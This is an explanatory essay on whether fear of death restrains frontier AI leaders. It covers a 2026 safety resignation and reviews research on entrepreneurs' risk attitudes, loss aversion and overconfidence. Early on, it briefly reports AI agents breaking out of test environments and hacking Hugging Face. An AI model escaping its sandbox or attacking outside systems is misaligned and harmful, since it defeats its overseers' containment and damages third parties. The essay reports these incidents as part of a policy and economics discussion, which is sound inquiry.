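# Risk-tolerant founders, winner-take-all rewards and the personal survival stake in frontier AI

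## Why might fear of death fail to make AI developers careful?

A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some leaders and employees of these companies say that such systems could one day kill everyone on Earth, including themselves. People who study AI risk have long asked whether this personal danger makes developers careful, and the question became a public one in September 2026.

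On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, mostly at Anthropic's rival OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, and a self-improving one would build its own successors.

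Staff had quit over safety before, and few outsiders noticed. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reports that Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew about 6 million views on X while Coxon's drew 169 million in five days, and attributes the difference to the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that he himself put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear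 into a wildfire*, gives more weight to the months before, and both explanations are probably right. Over the summer OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so by September people were ready to be alarmed.

Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026), while President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). In a Blue Rose Research poll of roughly 2,300 people, 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Franzen, who cites the poll in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), notes that the firm leans Democratic and that critics have accused it of asking leading questions. The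 poll is also dated 9 September, so it can hardly measure the effect of a post from the evening before.

In his thread, Coxon had anticipated a question that kept coming up: if these people truly believe this, why are they still building it?

### The survival-stake argument

Some people ask this question out of bafflement. Others mean it as a reassurance that AI can't be that dangerous, because its developers would die too and are still building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state this argument clearly, though they reject it. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill us all. In an online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they expect many readers to object that the companies would then be acting against their own interests, since "If everyone dies, they die too."

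There is a serious case that fear of death should make AI developers careful. Almost nobody wants to die or wants their children to die, and founders can't enjoy a fortune if they are dead. Developers also know more about the danger than anyone else, because they see the alarming test results first and work with models that the public has never used. A banker who ruins a bank may keep last year's bonus, and an oil executive can live far from a spill, but an AI developer could not escape a catastrophe that kills everyone. We trust pilots partly because they are on the plane too. On this view, the wish to survive makes developers careful, as a regulator would, whether or not they are good people.

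If that is right, a decision by developers to go ahead also gives outsiders evidence that the risk is acceptable, because developers are the best-informed people and their own lives are at risk. Developers have also shown some caution. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

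AI developers may want to live and still not give up enough to avoid dying, just as people smoke and climb mountains. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer who had built a working rocket car and a rocket plane by 1929. Few people alive knew more about the danger of his engines, but he still stood next to them, and one exploded in 1930 and killed him. His death shows that expertise and a personal stake don't guarantee safety. A list of inventors killed by their inventions shows little about how common such deaths are, since nobody has compared it with the inventors who took care and lived.

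### The reply as a chain of claims

A more systematic reply is that the people who decide what frontier AI companies train and release are unrepresentative of humanity, and that their position pushes them further towards the gamble. These people are, above all, Sam Altman at OpenAI, Amodei at Anthropic, Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind, Elon Musk at xAI and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. Employees such as Coxon and Hubinger matter here mainly as witnesses.

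The reply bundles together five claims:

1. Risk-takers enter. Founding a company is a gamble that usually fails, so people who hate gambling tend to keep their salaries.
2. The winners come from the lucky among them. When many people make large bets, the top places go to those whose bets came off, and from outside their luck looks like judgement.
3. Their boldness extends to deadly risks. Someone who will stake a company on a hunch will also accept a higher chance of being killed.
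4. The reward is private and everyone shares the loss. The winner collects money, fame and power, while the catastrophe falls on eight billion people, of whom the winner is one.
5. Rivalry removes what restraint is left. A leader who would gladly wait if alone in the field will not wait while a competitor catches up.

This argument depends on five claims, any of which could be false. Founders may be no more risk-tolerant than the managers they hire. Skill, rather than risk-taking, may explain which founders succeed. People who take large risks in business may still be careful about their physical safety. Even if each claim had an 80% chance of being true and the five were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

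That sum is a little unfair to the reply, whose conclusion doesn't need every link. The last two could keep the survival stake from producing caution even in a company run by timid people. The first three are claims about character, and without the third, a founder's record of business gambles is no evidence of how that founder treats a risk of death. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the most hostile critics of these companies, don't rely on the claims about character. They deny that the leaders are especially reckless. In their view, startup founders always overrate their chances, AI researchers have grown used to horrifying odds, and AI is unusual in how much harm a failure would do.

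### Risk, loss and pay in small sums

Economists have precise terms for this, and a choice between two offers illustrates most of them. One offer is 150 euros for certain. The other is a coin toss that pays 300 euros or nothing.

The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For the coin toss that is 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 = 150 euros, the same as the sure offer. Most people would still take the sure money, and *utility*, a number for how much an outcome matters to a particular person, explains why. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the euros they receive. The sure 150 euros gives them a utility of 12.2. The coin toss gives them, on average, half the utility of 300 euros, which is half of 17.3, or about 8.7. A sure 75 euros would give them the same. This person is *risk-averse*, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with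 the same expected value. A more risk-tolerant person might want 140 euros to give up the toss, and a person who loves risk would turn down 160.

*Loss aversion*, by contrast, means feeling losses more strongly than equal gains. A coin toss that wins 150 euros or loses 100 gains 25 on average. Someone who feels each lost euro twice as strongly as a gained one values it at 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200 = −25 and refuses. This person's choices depend on where they draw the line between gain and loss, so loss aversion can make an entrepreneur bolder or more timid depending on whether second place feels like a gain or a defeat.

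In both examples the odds are known. *Ambiguity aversion* is a dislike of gambles whose odds are unknown. Someone might be offered 300 euros for drawing a red ball, either from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or from one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. An ambiguity-averse person prefers the first urn, even though nothing in the description makes red less likely in the second. The odds of an AI catastrophe are also unknown. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that inside a lab a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while the public hears it as a safety alarm, as if an aircraft maker had given those odds before take-off. This uncertainty would give developers an extra reason to hold back only if they are ambiguity-averse.

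Finally, the way people are paid can lead them to choose a gamble even if they don't like risk. Suppose a manager receives half of whatever a project earns above 150 euros and loses nothing if it earns less. A safe project that earns exactly 150 pays the manager nothing. A coin toss between 300 and nothing pays the manager 75 half the time, or 37.50 on average. Even a coin toss between 240 and nothing pays the manager 22.50 on average, although the project itself earns an average of only 120. The manager has a *convex payoff*, sharing in gains above 150 but not in losses below it, which fall on the project's owner. Wider swings in results therefore raise the manager's average pay.

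### Taste, belief and incentive

These definitions help distinguish three explanations for what people call "gambling." A leader may go ahead with a dangerous project because they like risk, because they are optimistic about the odds, or because they would lose out by waiting.

Suppose a chief executive can launch a powerful new system now or spend another six months on safety tests. Launching now brings first place, with a utility of 10, unless the system causes a catastrophe that kills the chief executive, with a utility of −100. The true chance of that catastrophe is 10%. Waiting brings a safe second place, with a utility of 5. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them much.

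| Leader | Launch now | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, well informed, no rival | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 | 5 | Waits |
| Bold: death counts as −30 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 | 5 | Launches |
| Optimistic: believes the chance is 1% | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 | 5 | Launches |
| Racing: a rival will launch an equally dangerous system if this company waits | −1 | 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 | Launches |

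The last three leaders all launch on the same day, but only the second has an unusual appetite for risk. The optimist underestimates the danger and would be horrified to learn the real odds. The racer knows the odds and hates them, but launches because waiting would leave the danger in place and give the prize to someone else.

The racer's choice also depends on how careful it thinks the rival is. If the rival were careful enough to halve the risk, waiting would be worth 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25, better than the −1 from racing, and the racer would let the rival go first. Coxon, who made the phrase "gambling with our lives" famous, wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly", and so feel they must get there first. At OpenAI, by contrast, he thought many people had not deeply taken in what was at stake. He therefore explained Anthropic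 mostly by incentive and OpenAI mostly by belief. He called the race a "hubristic gamble", but he did not claim that either company was full of people who enjoy danger.

Belief is the hardest of the three to establish, because the number someone gives in public may not be the one they act on. Sceptics have long suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products look powerful, but Coxon reported that executives play down their fears to the press. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many leaders accept the arguments in the abstract without ever picturing their own friends dead, in which case fear of death would do little to restrain them. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and that life inside the labs distorts the forecasts of the people who work there. He may be right, but a leader who sincerely believed in a 10% chance of extinction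 and launched anyway would still be gambling, because they acted on the odds as they saw them.

The three explanations call for different remedies. An enforceable agreement that binds the rival would return the racer to the first row of the table, where waiting is worth 5. It would not slow the bold leader or the optimist unless it bound them too. Better evidence about the danger would sway only the optimist, so the bold leader would have to be overruled or replaced. In keeping with his diagnosis, Coxon asked for coordination through pacing agreements between American companies and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable.

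The heads of the companies have asked for something similar, but their request is hard to interpret. In July 2026 more than 1,000 people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, observes that most people who sign such warnings then go back to building more powerful AI. A leader trapped in a race would sign sincerely and still go back to building. But a bold or optimistic leader could also sign, and would give up nothing as long as nobody acted on the letter.

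## Are entrepreneurs more willing to take risks than managers and other people?

The reply to the survival-stake argument starts with who founds companies. In an essay published in 1755, Richard Cantillon described entrepreneurs as people who bear risk, and many economists have built on his idea. The best-known modern version is a 1979 model by Richard Kihlstrom and Jean-Jacques Laffont, in which everyone is equally able and chooses between a steady wage and the uncertain profits of running a firm. Suppose the wage is 40,000 euros a year and a firm earns either 120,000 or nothing, with equal chances. Someone who cares only about averages founds the firm, because it earns 60,000 on average, while someone whose utility is the square root of their income values the firm at a sure 30,000 and takes the job. If too many people found firms, they compete for workers and push wages up until some of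 them return to employment, leaving the people who mind risk least to run the firms.

Founding a company is risky. *Personality Traits of Entrepreneurs* (Kerr, Kerr and Xu, 2017), a review of research since 2000, reports that over half of startups have stopped operating after six years and that 75% of entrepreneurs leave with no equity. But people may accept a risk without liking it. Some founders are better at business than other people, so the same venture is a better bet for them. Others want to be their own boss so much that they accept a risk they hate. The model leaves out both possibilities, so founders' attitudes to risk have to be measured directly.

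Whether entrepreneurs appear more willing to take risks often depends on whether researchers compare them with ordinary employees or with hired managers. Employees are the natural comparison for testing the claim that AI leaders are bolder than other people, while the claim that founders in particular are the problem should be tested against hired managers.

### The quarrel over founders and managers

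In a 2001 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled earlier studies, Wayne Stewart and Philip Roth concluded that entrepreneurs are more inclined to take risks than managers, especially entrepreneurs who want their firms to grow. Miner and Raju (2004), in *Risk propensity differences between managers and entrepreneurs*, added 14 studies that the first analysis had left out. Those studies suggested that entrepreneurs avoid risk more than managers do, and Miner and Raju concluded that the question was unresolved.

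In *Data quality affects meta-analytic conclusions*, Stewart and Roth (2004) replied that several of the added studies used overlapping samples or measured something other than risk-taking. Their new analysis supported their original conclusion overall, but the result depended heavily on the test. Entrepreneurs scored 0.31 standard deviations above managers on "objective" tests, which have fixed answers, but 0.35 below them on the Miner Sentence Completion Scale, where people finish sentences and a scorer infers their attitudes.

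A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.31 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen entrepreneur would be more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen manager about 59% of the time. With a gap of −0.35, it would be about 40%. So even in the result most favourable to the theory, the two groups mostly overlap. Which group appears more willing to take risks depends on whose test one trusts.

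Xu and Ruef (2004), in *The myth of the risk-tolerant entrepreneur*, used survey data to compare 830 people who were starting a business with 431 who were not, all recruited by dialling random American phone numbers. The survey asked everyone to choose one of three hypothetical ventures: a 20% chance of a $5 million profit, a 50% chance of $2 million, or an 80% chance of $1.25 million. Each is worth $1 million on average. The founders favoured the safer ventures more than the other people did. Xu and Ruef suggest that many founders want independence and an identity as a business owner more than they want riches, and a large gamble would put both at risk. However, no money depended on the answers, and most people who start a business in America are not trying to build a huge company.

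### The Dutch experiment

The most thorough comparison, *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2016), covered 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees in the Netherlands. It used both self-ratings and choices for real money. Entrepreneurs had to help run a company and own at least 5% of it, and 82% had founded theirs. Managers had to have at least two subordinates and could not have started the firm. The managers closely resembled the entrepreneurs in age, sex and education, while the employees were younger, more often women and less educated.

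The paid part used price lists. In the first list, participants chose ten times between a coin toss for 300 euros or nothing and a sure amount that rose from 25 to 250 euros. The earlier they switched to the sure amount, the more they disliked risk. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would switch at around 150 euros.

A second list tested loss aversion. Participants could refuse a coin toss or accept it and either win 6 euros or lose between 1 and 10. The stakes were deliberately small because ordinary risk aversion should hardly matter for such sums. Someone who turns down a toss that could win them 6 euros or lose them 4 probably does so because they dislike losing.

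The third list measured ambiguity aversion with the two urns from the earlier example, only one of which has a known mixture of balls. Drawing a red ball from the known urn paid 300 euros, while the prize for drawing a red ball from the unknown urn rose from 250 to 475 euros down the list. Separately, participants rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.

| Average score | Entrepreneurs | Managers | Employees |
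|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks (0–10) | 6.90 | 6.31 | 5.80 |
| Times they took the sure money (of 10) | 5.03 | 5.17 | 5.78 |
| Times they refused a possible loss (of 10) | 4.77 | 5.08 | 5.29 |
| Times they chose the known urn (of 10) | 5.88 | 5.90 | 5.54 |

Entrepreneurs rated their own boldness clearly higher than managers rated theirs, but when money was involved the two groups handled the 300-euro toss almost identically. Both were bolder than employees. Entrepreneurs and managers avoided the unknown urn equally often. They avoided it slightly more often than employees did, but this difference disappeared once Koudstaal and colleagues took account of education, experience and income. Entrepreneurs differed from both other groups only in the second list, where they were more willing to risk a loss.

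The difference in loss aversion between entrepreneurs and managers is real but small. On average, entrepreneurs refused a possible loss in 0.31 fewer of ten choices than managers did, a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations. If one entrepreneur and one manager were picked at random, the entrepreneur would be the less loss-averse about 53% of the time. The gap in self-ratings is nearly three times as large in standard deviations.

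A businessman's fear of losing 10 euros may not show much, so the researchers ran a second experiment with a possible gain of 300 euros against a possible loss of up to 350. It included 697 entrepreneurs, 265 managers and 969 employees, most of them new participants. Entrepreneurs refused 2.68 of eight gambles on average, compared with 3.51 for managers and 3.70 for employees. When a gamble involved only gains or only losses, entrepreneurs again chose much as managers did. They differed when they had to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss, as people do when they put money into a business.

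In the second experiment, the researchers also offered to sell a bread tray to half of the participants, and gave the other half the tray and offered to buy it back. People usually ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it, because giving it up feels like a loss. Managers who had been given the tray asked for 1.86 times what the other managers would pay. The ratio was 2.00 for employees and only 1.65 for entrepreneurs. A taste for risk can't explain the entrepreneurs' lower ratio, because this test involved no gambling.

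The comparisons involving larger businesses are more relevant to AI companies. The 446 entrepreneurs with incorporated firms, a group that excludes most self-employed people, were less risk-averse than the average manager in the paid choices. Compared with the 66 managers who were chief executives, they were less loss-averse but did not differ in risk aversion. A board that replaced a founder with a hired chief executive might therefore get someone about as willing to take risks but more averse to losses.

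### A building full of startups

Founders seem more distinctive in an American study of people much closer to the technology industry. Kerr, Kerr and Dalton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members*, surveyed the tenants of CIC, a chain of shared offices that began next to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Android started there before Google bought it, and startups based at CIC have raised more than $7 billion in venture capital. Of the 999 people in the main sample, 18.5% were founders, 13.5% led a company they hadn't founded, and the rest were employees, some of whom held patents.

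Participants rated how much they enjoyed taking risks in general and with money. As a reward for finishing the survey, they also chose between a sure $5 gift card and a lottery for a $2,000 card. The lottery was worth $2 on average, so anyone who chose it gave up $3 in expected value. The ranking was the same on all three measures. Founders were 22 to 41% more risk-tolerant than ordinary employees, non-founder leaders were 13 to 24% more so, and employees with patents were 5 to 16% more so.

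These percentages compare scores on rating scales and the shares of people who entered a lottery, so they don't show that founders would stake 41% more on a hunch. The lottery is also a rather weak test, since 59% of people who rated their general risk tolerance at 7 or lower out of 10 entered it, compared with 71% of those at 8 or above. Five dollars may be too little to matter to people in a venture-backed office, and the comparisons did not adjust for wealth. The founders' lead over other company heads was smallest on the lottery, which was the only measure of actual behavior.

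Still, the ordering resembles the Dutch one. Founders and other leaders were both more willing to take risks than employees, while the gap between founders and other leaders was smaller and less certain. Serial founders reported more risk tolerance than first-time founders. Kerr, Kerr and Dalton warn against reading too much into these results, because a one-time survey can't separate a lifelong trait from the effects of having founded a company.

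### Why do self-ratings and paid choices disagree?

Entrepreneurs usually describe themselves as risk-takers but take much the same risks as other people when money is at stake. Cooper and Saral (2023), in *Exploring Entrepreneurship with Experimental Economics*, review the paid experiments and call the results mixed. Studies in Denmark and China, among others, found no difference in risk aversion, while a few found that entrepreneurs took more risks than employees or students.

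Part of the explanation is that people use the word "risk" more loosely than economists do. In the Dutch data, self-rated boldness correlated with all three paid measures, which covered attitudes to risk, loss and ambiguity. An entrepreneur who minds losses less than a manager will say "I take risks," even if both would treat a coin toss for 300 euros the same way.

Entrepreneurs may also call themselves bold because they know people expect it. The invitation to the first Dutch experiment said that it would compare entrepreneurs with managers and employees, which may have encouraged them to fit that image. The second invitation didn't mention the comparison and entrepreneurs still rated themselves as bolder, so the wording can't fully explain the difference. Self-ratings were also a poor guide to behaviour. Their correlation with the paid risk choices was only 0.17, where 1 would be perfect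 agreement and 0 none. An earlier version of the paper, *Risk, Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2014), reported that the link was weaker among entrepreneurs than among employees. A founder's claim to love risk is therefore little evidence of how he would choose.

Paid experiments have their own weaknesses. In the first Dutch experiment, only one in 62 entrepreneurs and managers and one in 196 employees received money. A single list of coin tosses is also a noisy measure of risk tolerance, which makes groups look more alike than they are. In a 2010 American study described by Kerr, Kerr and Xu, Ahn estimated that ignoring this measurement error would hide about 90% of the effect of risk tolerance on who becomes self-employed. Some of the experiments that found no difference also used odd comparison groups. The Danish one, for example, recruited its non-entrepreneurs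 at an entrepreneurship trade fair.

The failure to find a difference between founders and managers is evidence against a large one, since the Dutch samples were big enough to detect a gap in loss aversion of only a third of one choice out of ten. A smaller difference could still exist.

### Liking the contest

A coin toss doesn't capture the risks founders take in dealing with other people. Holm, Opper and Nee (2013) tested both kinds of risk in China with 700 entrepreneurs from relatively successful businesses and a control group from the local population. The entrepreneurs gambled no more than the control group, whether or not the odds were known. But when participants could take a sure payment or enter a quiz contest against others, the entrepreneurs entered more often, and the difference was larger with three opponents than with one. They were also more willing to let a stranger decide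 their payoff, which requires trust, than to leave it to a lottery over the same amounts.

The Chinese entrepreneurs entered the quiz more often even when they did not overrate their standing against the others, so overconfidence does not fully explain their choice. Urbig and colleagues recruited people in a German shopping mall in 2020 and let them compete at rolling a die, which takes no skill. Entrepreneurs still chose to compete more often than other people. In Vietnam, however, Balafoutas and colleagues found in 2021 that entrepreneurs were keener to compete only when others could see their choice. In private they were less keen than salaried workers. Cooper and Saral, who summarise these experiments, judge the evidence that entrepreneurs like competing to be stronger than the evidence that they like risk.

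This finding seems the most relevant to AI, because a leader who is cautious with coin tosses but can't resist a contest could still end up in a dangerous race. Yet entrepreneurs who like to compete don't necessarily refuse to back down. In 2019 Holm and colleagues had heads of Chinese firms play chicken, a game in which a player who yields loses something, but both players do very badly if neither yields. The business leaders played less aggressively than other people. They also cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other.

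### Does founding a firm make people bolder?

Most of these studies tested people who were already running companies, so the difference could have arisen after they started. Founders may get used to losing money, and managers may become more timid because organisations often blame them more for a loss than they praise them for a gain. Koudstaal and colleagues say their study can't determine the direction of causation. In their study, 71% of the entrepreneurs had once been managers.

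Success may also change people's answers to questions about risk. Cho and Orazem (2021), in *How endogenous risk preferences and sample selection affect analysis of firm survival*, point out that a risk attitude measured after someone has started a firm partly reflects how well the firm has done. A sample of current entrepreneurs also leaves out those who failed, so researchers may mistake the survivors' attitudes for those of everyone who started a firm.

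In *Predicting entrepreneurship from brain structure and neural responses to risk and ambiguity*, Halko, Lahti and colleagues (2025) trained a machine-learning model to tell entrepreneurs from employees, many of whom had managerial duties. The most accurate version combined people's decisions with their brain activity during gambles with known odds. This suggests that the two groups process risk differently, even where counting their choices might not reveal it. But brain scans have the same problem here, because the entrepreneurs already ran companies when they were scanned, and years of doing so could change how a brain responds.

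The better method is to measure risk tolerance before people become entrepreneurs. Ahn used a long-running American survey and found that people one standard deviation more risk-tolerant than average were 13% more likely to become self-employed. Hvide and Panos used records of about 400,000 Norwegian men who had full-time jobs in 1993–94 to see which of them later founded a company. Men who owned shares, which suggests a tolerance for financial risk, were about 50% more likely to do so. Shareholders probably differed from other men in more than risk tolerance, but they had at least chosen to invest before they chose to start a company. Kerr, Kerr and Xu conclude from these and similar studies that risk-tolerant people are more likely to become entrepreneurs.

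That supports the claim that risk-tolerant people are more likely to become entrepreneurs, at least when entrepreneurs are compared with the general population. But the effect could also run the other way. Koudstaal and colleagues cite 2014 work by Brachert and Hyll, which found that changing occupation may itself shift how people rate their willingness to take risks. Selection and experience could easily both contribute, and either would leave a company with a somewhat bolder person in charge.

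### From shopkeepers to the heads of AI companies

Very few of the people in these studies resemble Sam Altman or Elon Musk. In the Dutch sample, 43% of the entrepreneurs had at most one employee, and about 1% had more than 500. The CIC founders are closer, but the typical firm there is small too. Kerr, Kerr and Xu write that "for every Jobs or Musk" there are thousands of other entrepreneurs, and that research on entrepreneurs is about these others.

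The stakes are just as far apart, since a person may happily toss a coin for 300 euros and still refuse to bet a company on one. Loss aversion is an especially poor guide to what a founder will do, because it can push either way. In *Missing the boat*, a study accepted for publication in 2003, Mullins and Forlani borrow an older distinction between the fear of sinking the boat (launching a venture that fails) and the fear of missing the boat (passing up a good one). A strong dislike of losing makes a leader who fears sinking the boat more cautious, but it makes one who fears missing it quicker to launch.

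AI leaders also often say that they work for the benefit of humanity, unlike most founders of small businesses. In the experiment behind *Risky business* (2025), 141 entrepreneurs made 2,538 choices between business opportunities, and the social entrepreneurs were more averse to risk than the commercial ones. The paper suggests that this is because social entrepreneurs also consider what other people stand to lose. This would be good news if it carried over to AI, where everyone stands to lose. But the evidence comes from an exploratory analysis done after the main result was in, and the heads of frontier AI companies are also commercial entrepreneurs.

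A small difference between averages can still produce a large difference at the extremes. If risk tolerance follows bell curves of equal width in both groups, the gap of 0.31 standard deviations that Stewart and Roth reported implies that between two and three founders in 1,000 are as risk-tolerant as the top one in 1,000 managers. If reaching the top of the AI industry selects for such people, its leaders could be exceptionally risk-tolerant even though the average founder differs little from the average manager.

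There is little evidence that risk-tolerant founders do better in business generally. Zhao and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis of 60 studies found that risk tolerance was correlated with wanting to start a firm but not with the firm's later performance. In Norway, companies founded by men who owned shares had about 25% lower sales than those founded by other men, possibly because cautious people, who are less likely to own shares, only leave a good job for an excellent idea. In German data, self-employed people with a moderate appetite for risk were 40% less likely to give up self-employment than those with a low or very high appetite. In the CIC survey, by contrast, leaders whose companies had raised more than $250,000 in venture funding appeared more risk-tolerant, but that comparison includes only companies that had survived until the survey.

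## Do founders like risk, or do they misjudge their chances?

In paid experiments, founders take about as much risk as hired managers, but in real life many of them make what looks like a bad bet. Hamilton (2000), in *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, estimated that after ten years in business, the median American business owner earned 35% less than he would have in a job.

Founders' savings are at risk too. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen (2002), in *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment*, studied privately held American companies. About three-quarters of the wealth in these companies belonged to households that had at least half of their net worth in them. On average, business-owning households kept over 70% of their private-company holdings in a single firm they helped run. Only about 34% of new firms lasted ten years.

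Economists often assume an investor with a "relative risk aversion" of two, who doesn't mind whether they keep their present income for life or toss a coin that will either double it or cut it by a third. One model suggests that such an investor would want about 10 percentage points a year more than the stock market pays to take the owners' risk. Between 1989 and 1998, the owners earned no more than the stock market paid. They did better in some other periods, and clearly beat the market between 1999 and 2007.

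Founders backed by venture capital are more like the heads of AI companies. The working paper of *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) put these founders' average payoff at $4.4 million. The published paper calculated that a founder with a risk aversion of two and less than $700,000 would still have been better off with a salary. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with about 96,000 companies. The average founder received $7.2 million after tax, but 84% received nothing and the top 2% collected 80% of the money. The 84% is probably slightly too high, because it assumes that founders who left early got nothing, when some who left Facebook early became rich.

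Each year, a company has about a 6.4% chance of being sold, listing on the stock market or shutting down. The average payoff when that happens is $7.2 million, which works out to about $460,000 per year of work (0.064 × $7.2 million). A founder who cared only about the average would give up that much salary a year. Someone with a risk aversion of two, $1 million in savings and a job that pays $367,000 after tax would give up only $35,000.

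Hall and Woodward conclude that startups attract people who mind risk less, have more money to begin with, prefer founding to employment, or are optimistic about their product. Any of these could explain why people accept such returns, so we can't tell from the returns alone which explanation is right.

### The option to quit

Gustavo Manso, a finance professor at Berkeley, argued in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* (2014) that founding a company is less risky than it looks because founders can quit if the company does badly.

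Suppose someone earns 100,000 euros a year and has an idea with a one-in-ten chance of paying 300,000 a year and a nine-in-ten chance of paying 50,000. Over ten years, the job pays 1 million euros. A founder who had to stick with the idea would earn 0.1 × 3 million + 0.9 × 0.5 million = 750,000 euros on average. But a founder who can tell after a year that the idea has failed, and can return to the old salary, would earn 0.1 × 3 million + 0.9 × 0.95 million = 1.155 million on average. The idea then pays more on average than the job, and the most the founder can lose is 50,000 euros instead of 500,000. In a survey taken during the first year, nine in ten such founders would still be earning half their old salary.

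Manso tested this on 5,415 Americans whom a survey had followed for decades. Almost 52% of their spells as entrepreneurs lasted less than two years, according to Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur's Livelihood If Failing in Business?*. People who quit within two years lost no pay when they returned to a job, while those who lasted longer ended up earning 10% to 20% more than their peers, as Alsever (2016) reports in *The Unexpected Payoff of Failure*. Dillon and Stanton found that the option to return to paid work is valuable enough to reverse the usual result that the median man loses by becoming self-employed.

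Founding also looks more attractive in American tax records, which capture high incomes better than surveys do. In *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship*, Bhandari, Kass and colleagues (2024) estimate that people who had tried self-employment earned $134,000 a year on average at age 55, compared with $79,000 for similar employees. Among the long-term self-employed, 57% still earned less than their matched peers. Bhandari and colleagues find it easy to explain why people take this risk if founders have some protection against the worst outcomes.

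So people may choose ordinary self-employment without an unusual taste for risk or a mistaken belief about their chances. Venture-backed founders are harder to explain this way. The tax study covers only businesses whose profits count as their owners' personal income, which excludes most venture-backed startups. In Azevedo and colleagues' data, companies that shut down had lasted 6.8 years on average, though individual founders may have left sooner.

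An AI researcher whose startup fails can usually find another well-paid job, so founding an AI company is weak evidence that someone likes danger. Being able to quit and find other work would not protect a founder from a catastrophe.

### Misjudged chances

Founders may also overrate their odds. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 new business owners. They found that 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, and a third were certain they would succeed. Only 39% gave other businesses like theirs odds that high.

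This optimism could explain much of founders' apparent taste for risk. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen found that businesses that survived had beaten the stock market by about 24 percentage points a year on average, so starting a business looks like an excellent investment to a founder who takes survival for granted.

However, people who have just put their savings into a business have reasons to sound confident, and some do have better prospects than their rivals. Founders could also be too optimistic as a group even if people judge their chances correctly on average, because those who overestimate their chances are more likely to start a company.

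In 1999 Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published an experiment designed to separate overconfidence from a taste for risk. In each round, players decided independently whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. Those who stayed out neither won nor lost money. The top-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. The ranking was random in some rounds and depended on skill at a quiz or puzzles in others. Someone who liked risk but wasn't overconfident would enter equally often in both kinds of round.

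The players entered more often when skill decided the ranking. According to Innovation Growth Lab, entrants as a group made an average of $16.87 per round when the ranking was random and lost $1.56 when it depended on skill. Since each entrant beyond the market's capacity cost the group $10, about two more people must have entered in a typical skill round. As Collins explains in *Overconfidence*, players who entered because they thought they were skilled seem to have forgotten that their opponents had entered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this mistake "reference group neglect". AI developers could make a similar mistake if each expects to be more careful than the others.

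There are other ways to read this result. Grieco and Hogarth argue that people like to bet on uncertain things in areas where they feel competent, even if they don't overrate their chances. Collins also describes a 2007 experiment by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered those that looked hard. Building frontier AI looks hard to almost everyone, so this kind of overconfidence may not explain who tries it.

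### Long shots and independence

A person can dislike variable earnings and still be attracted by a small chance of a very large prize. In *Career Lotto*, Grove, Jetter and Papps (2018) tracked 13,447 tennis players from the age of 13, in a sport where 1% of competitors earn almost half the prize money. Teenagers were less likely to continue when their predicted earnings were more variable, but more likely when those earnings included a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Without that chance, boys would have been 23% less likely to continue and girls 5% less likely.

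A similar liking for long shots could explain why founders who behave normally in a coin toss for 300 euros choose ventures that will probably pay them nothing. But the researchers calculated the odds from rankings and didn't ask the players what they believed, so a teenager who overestimates a tiny chance would behave like one who knows the odds and likes long shots. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen add that anyone who wants a long shot can buy one more easily in the financial markets.

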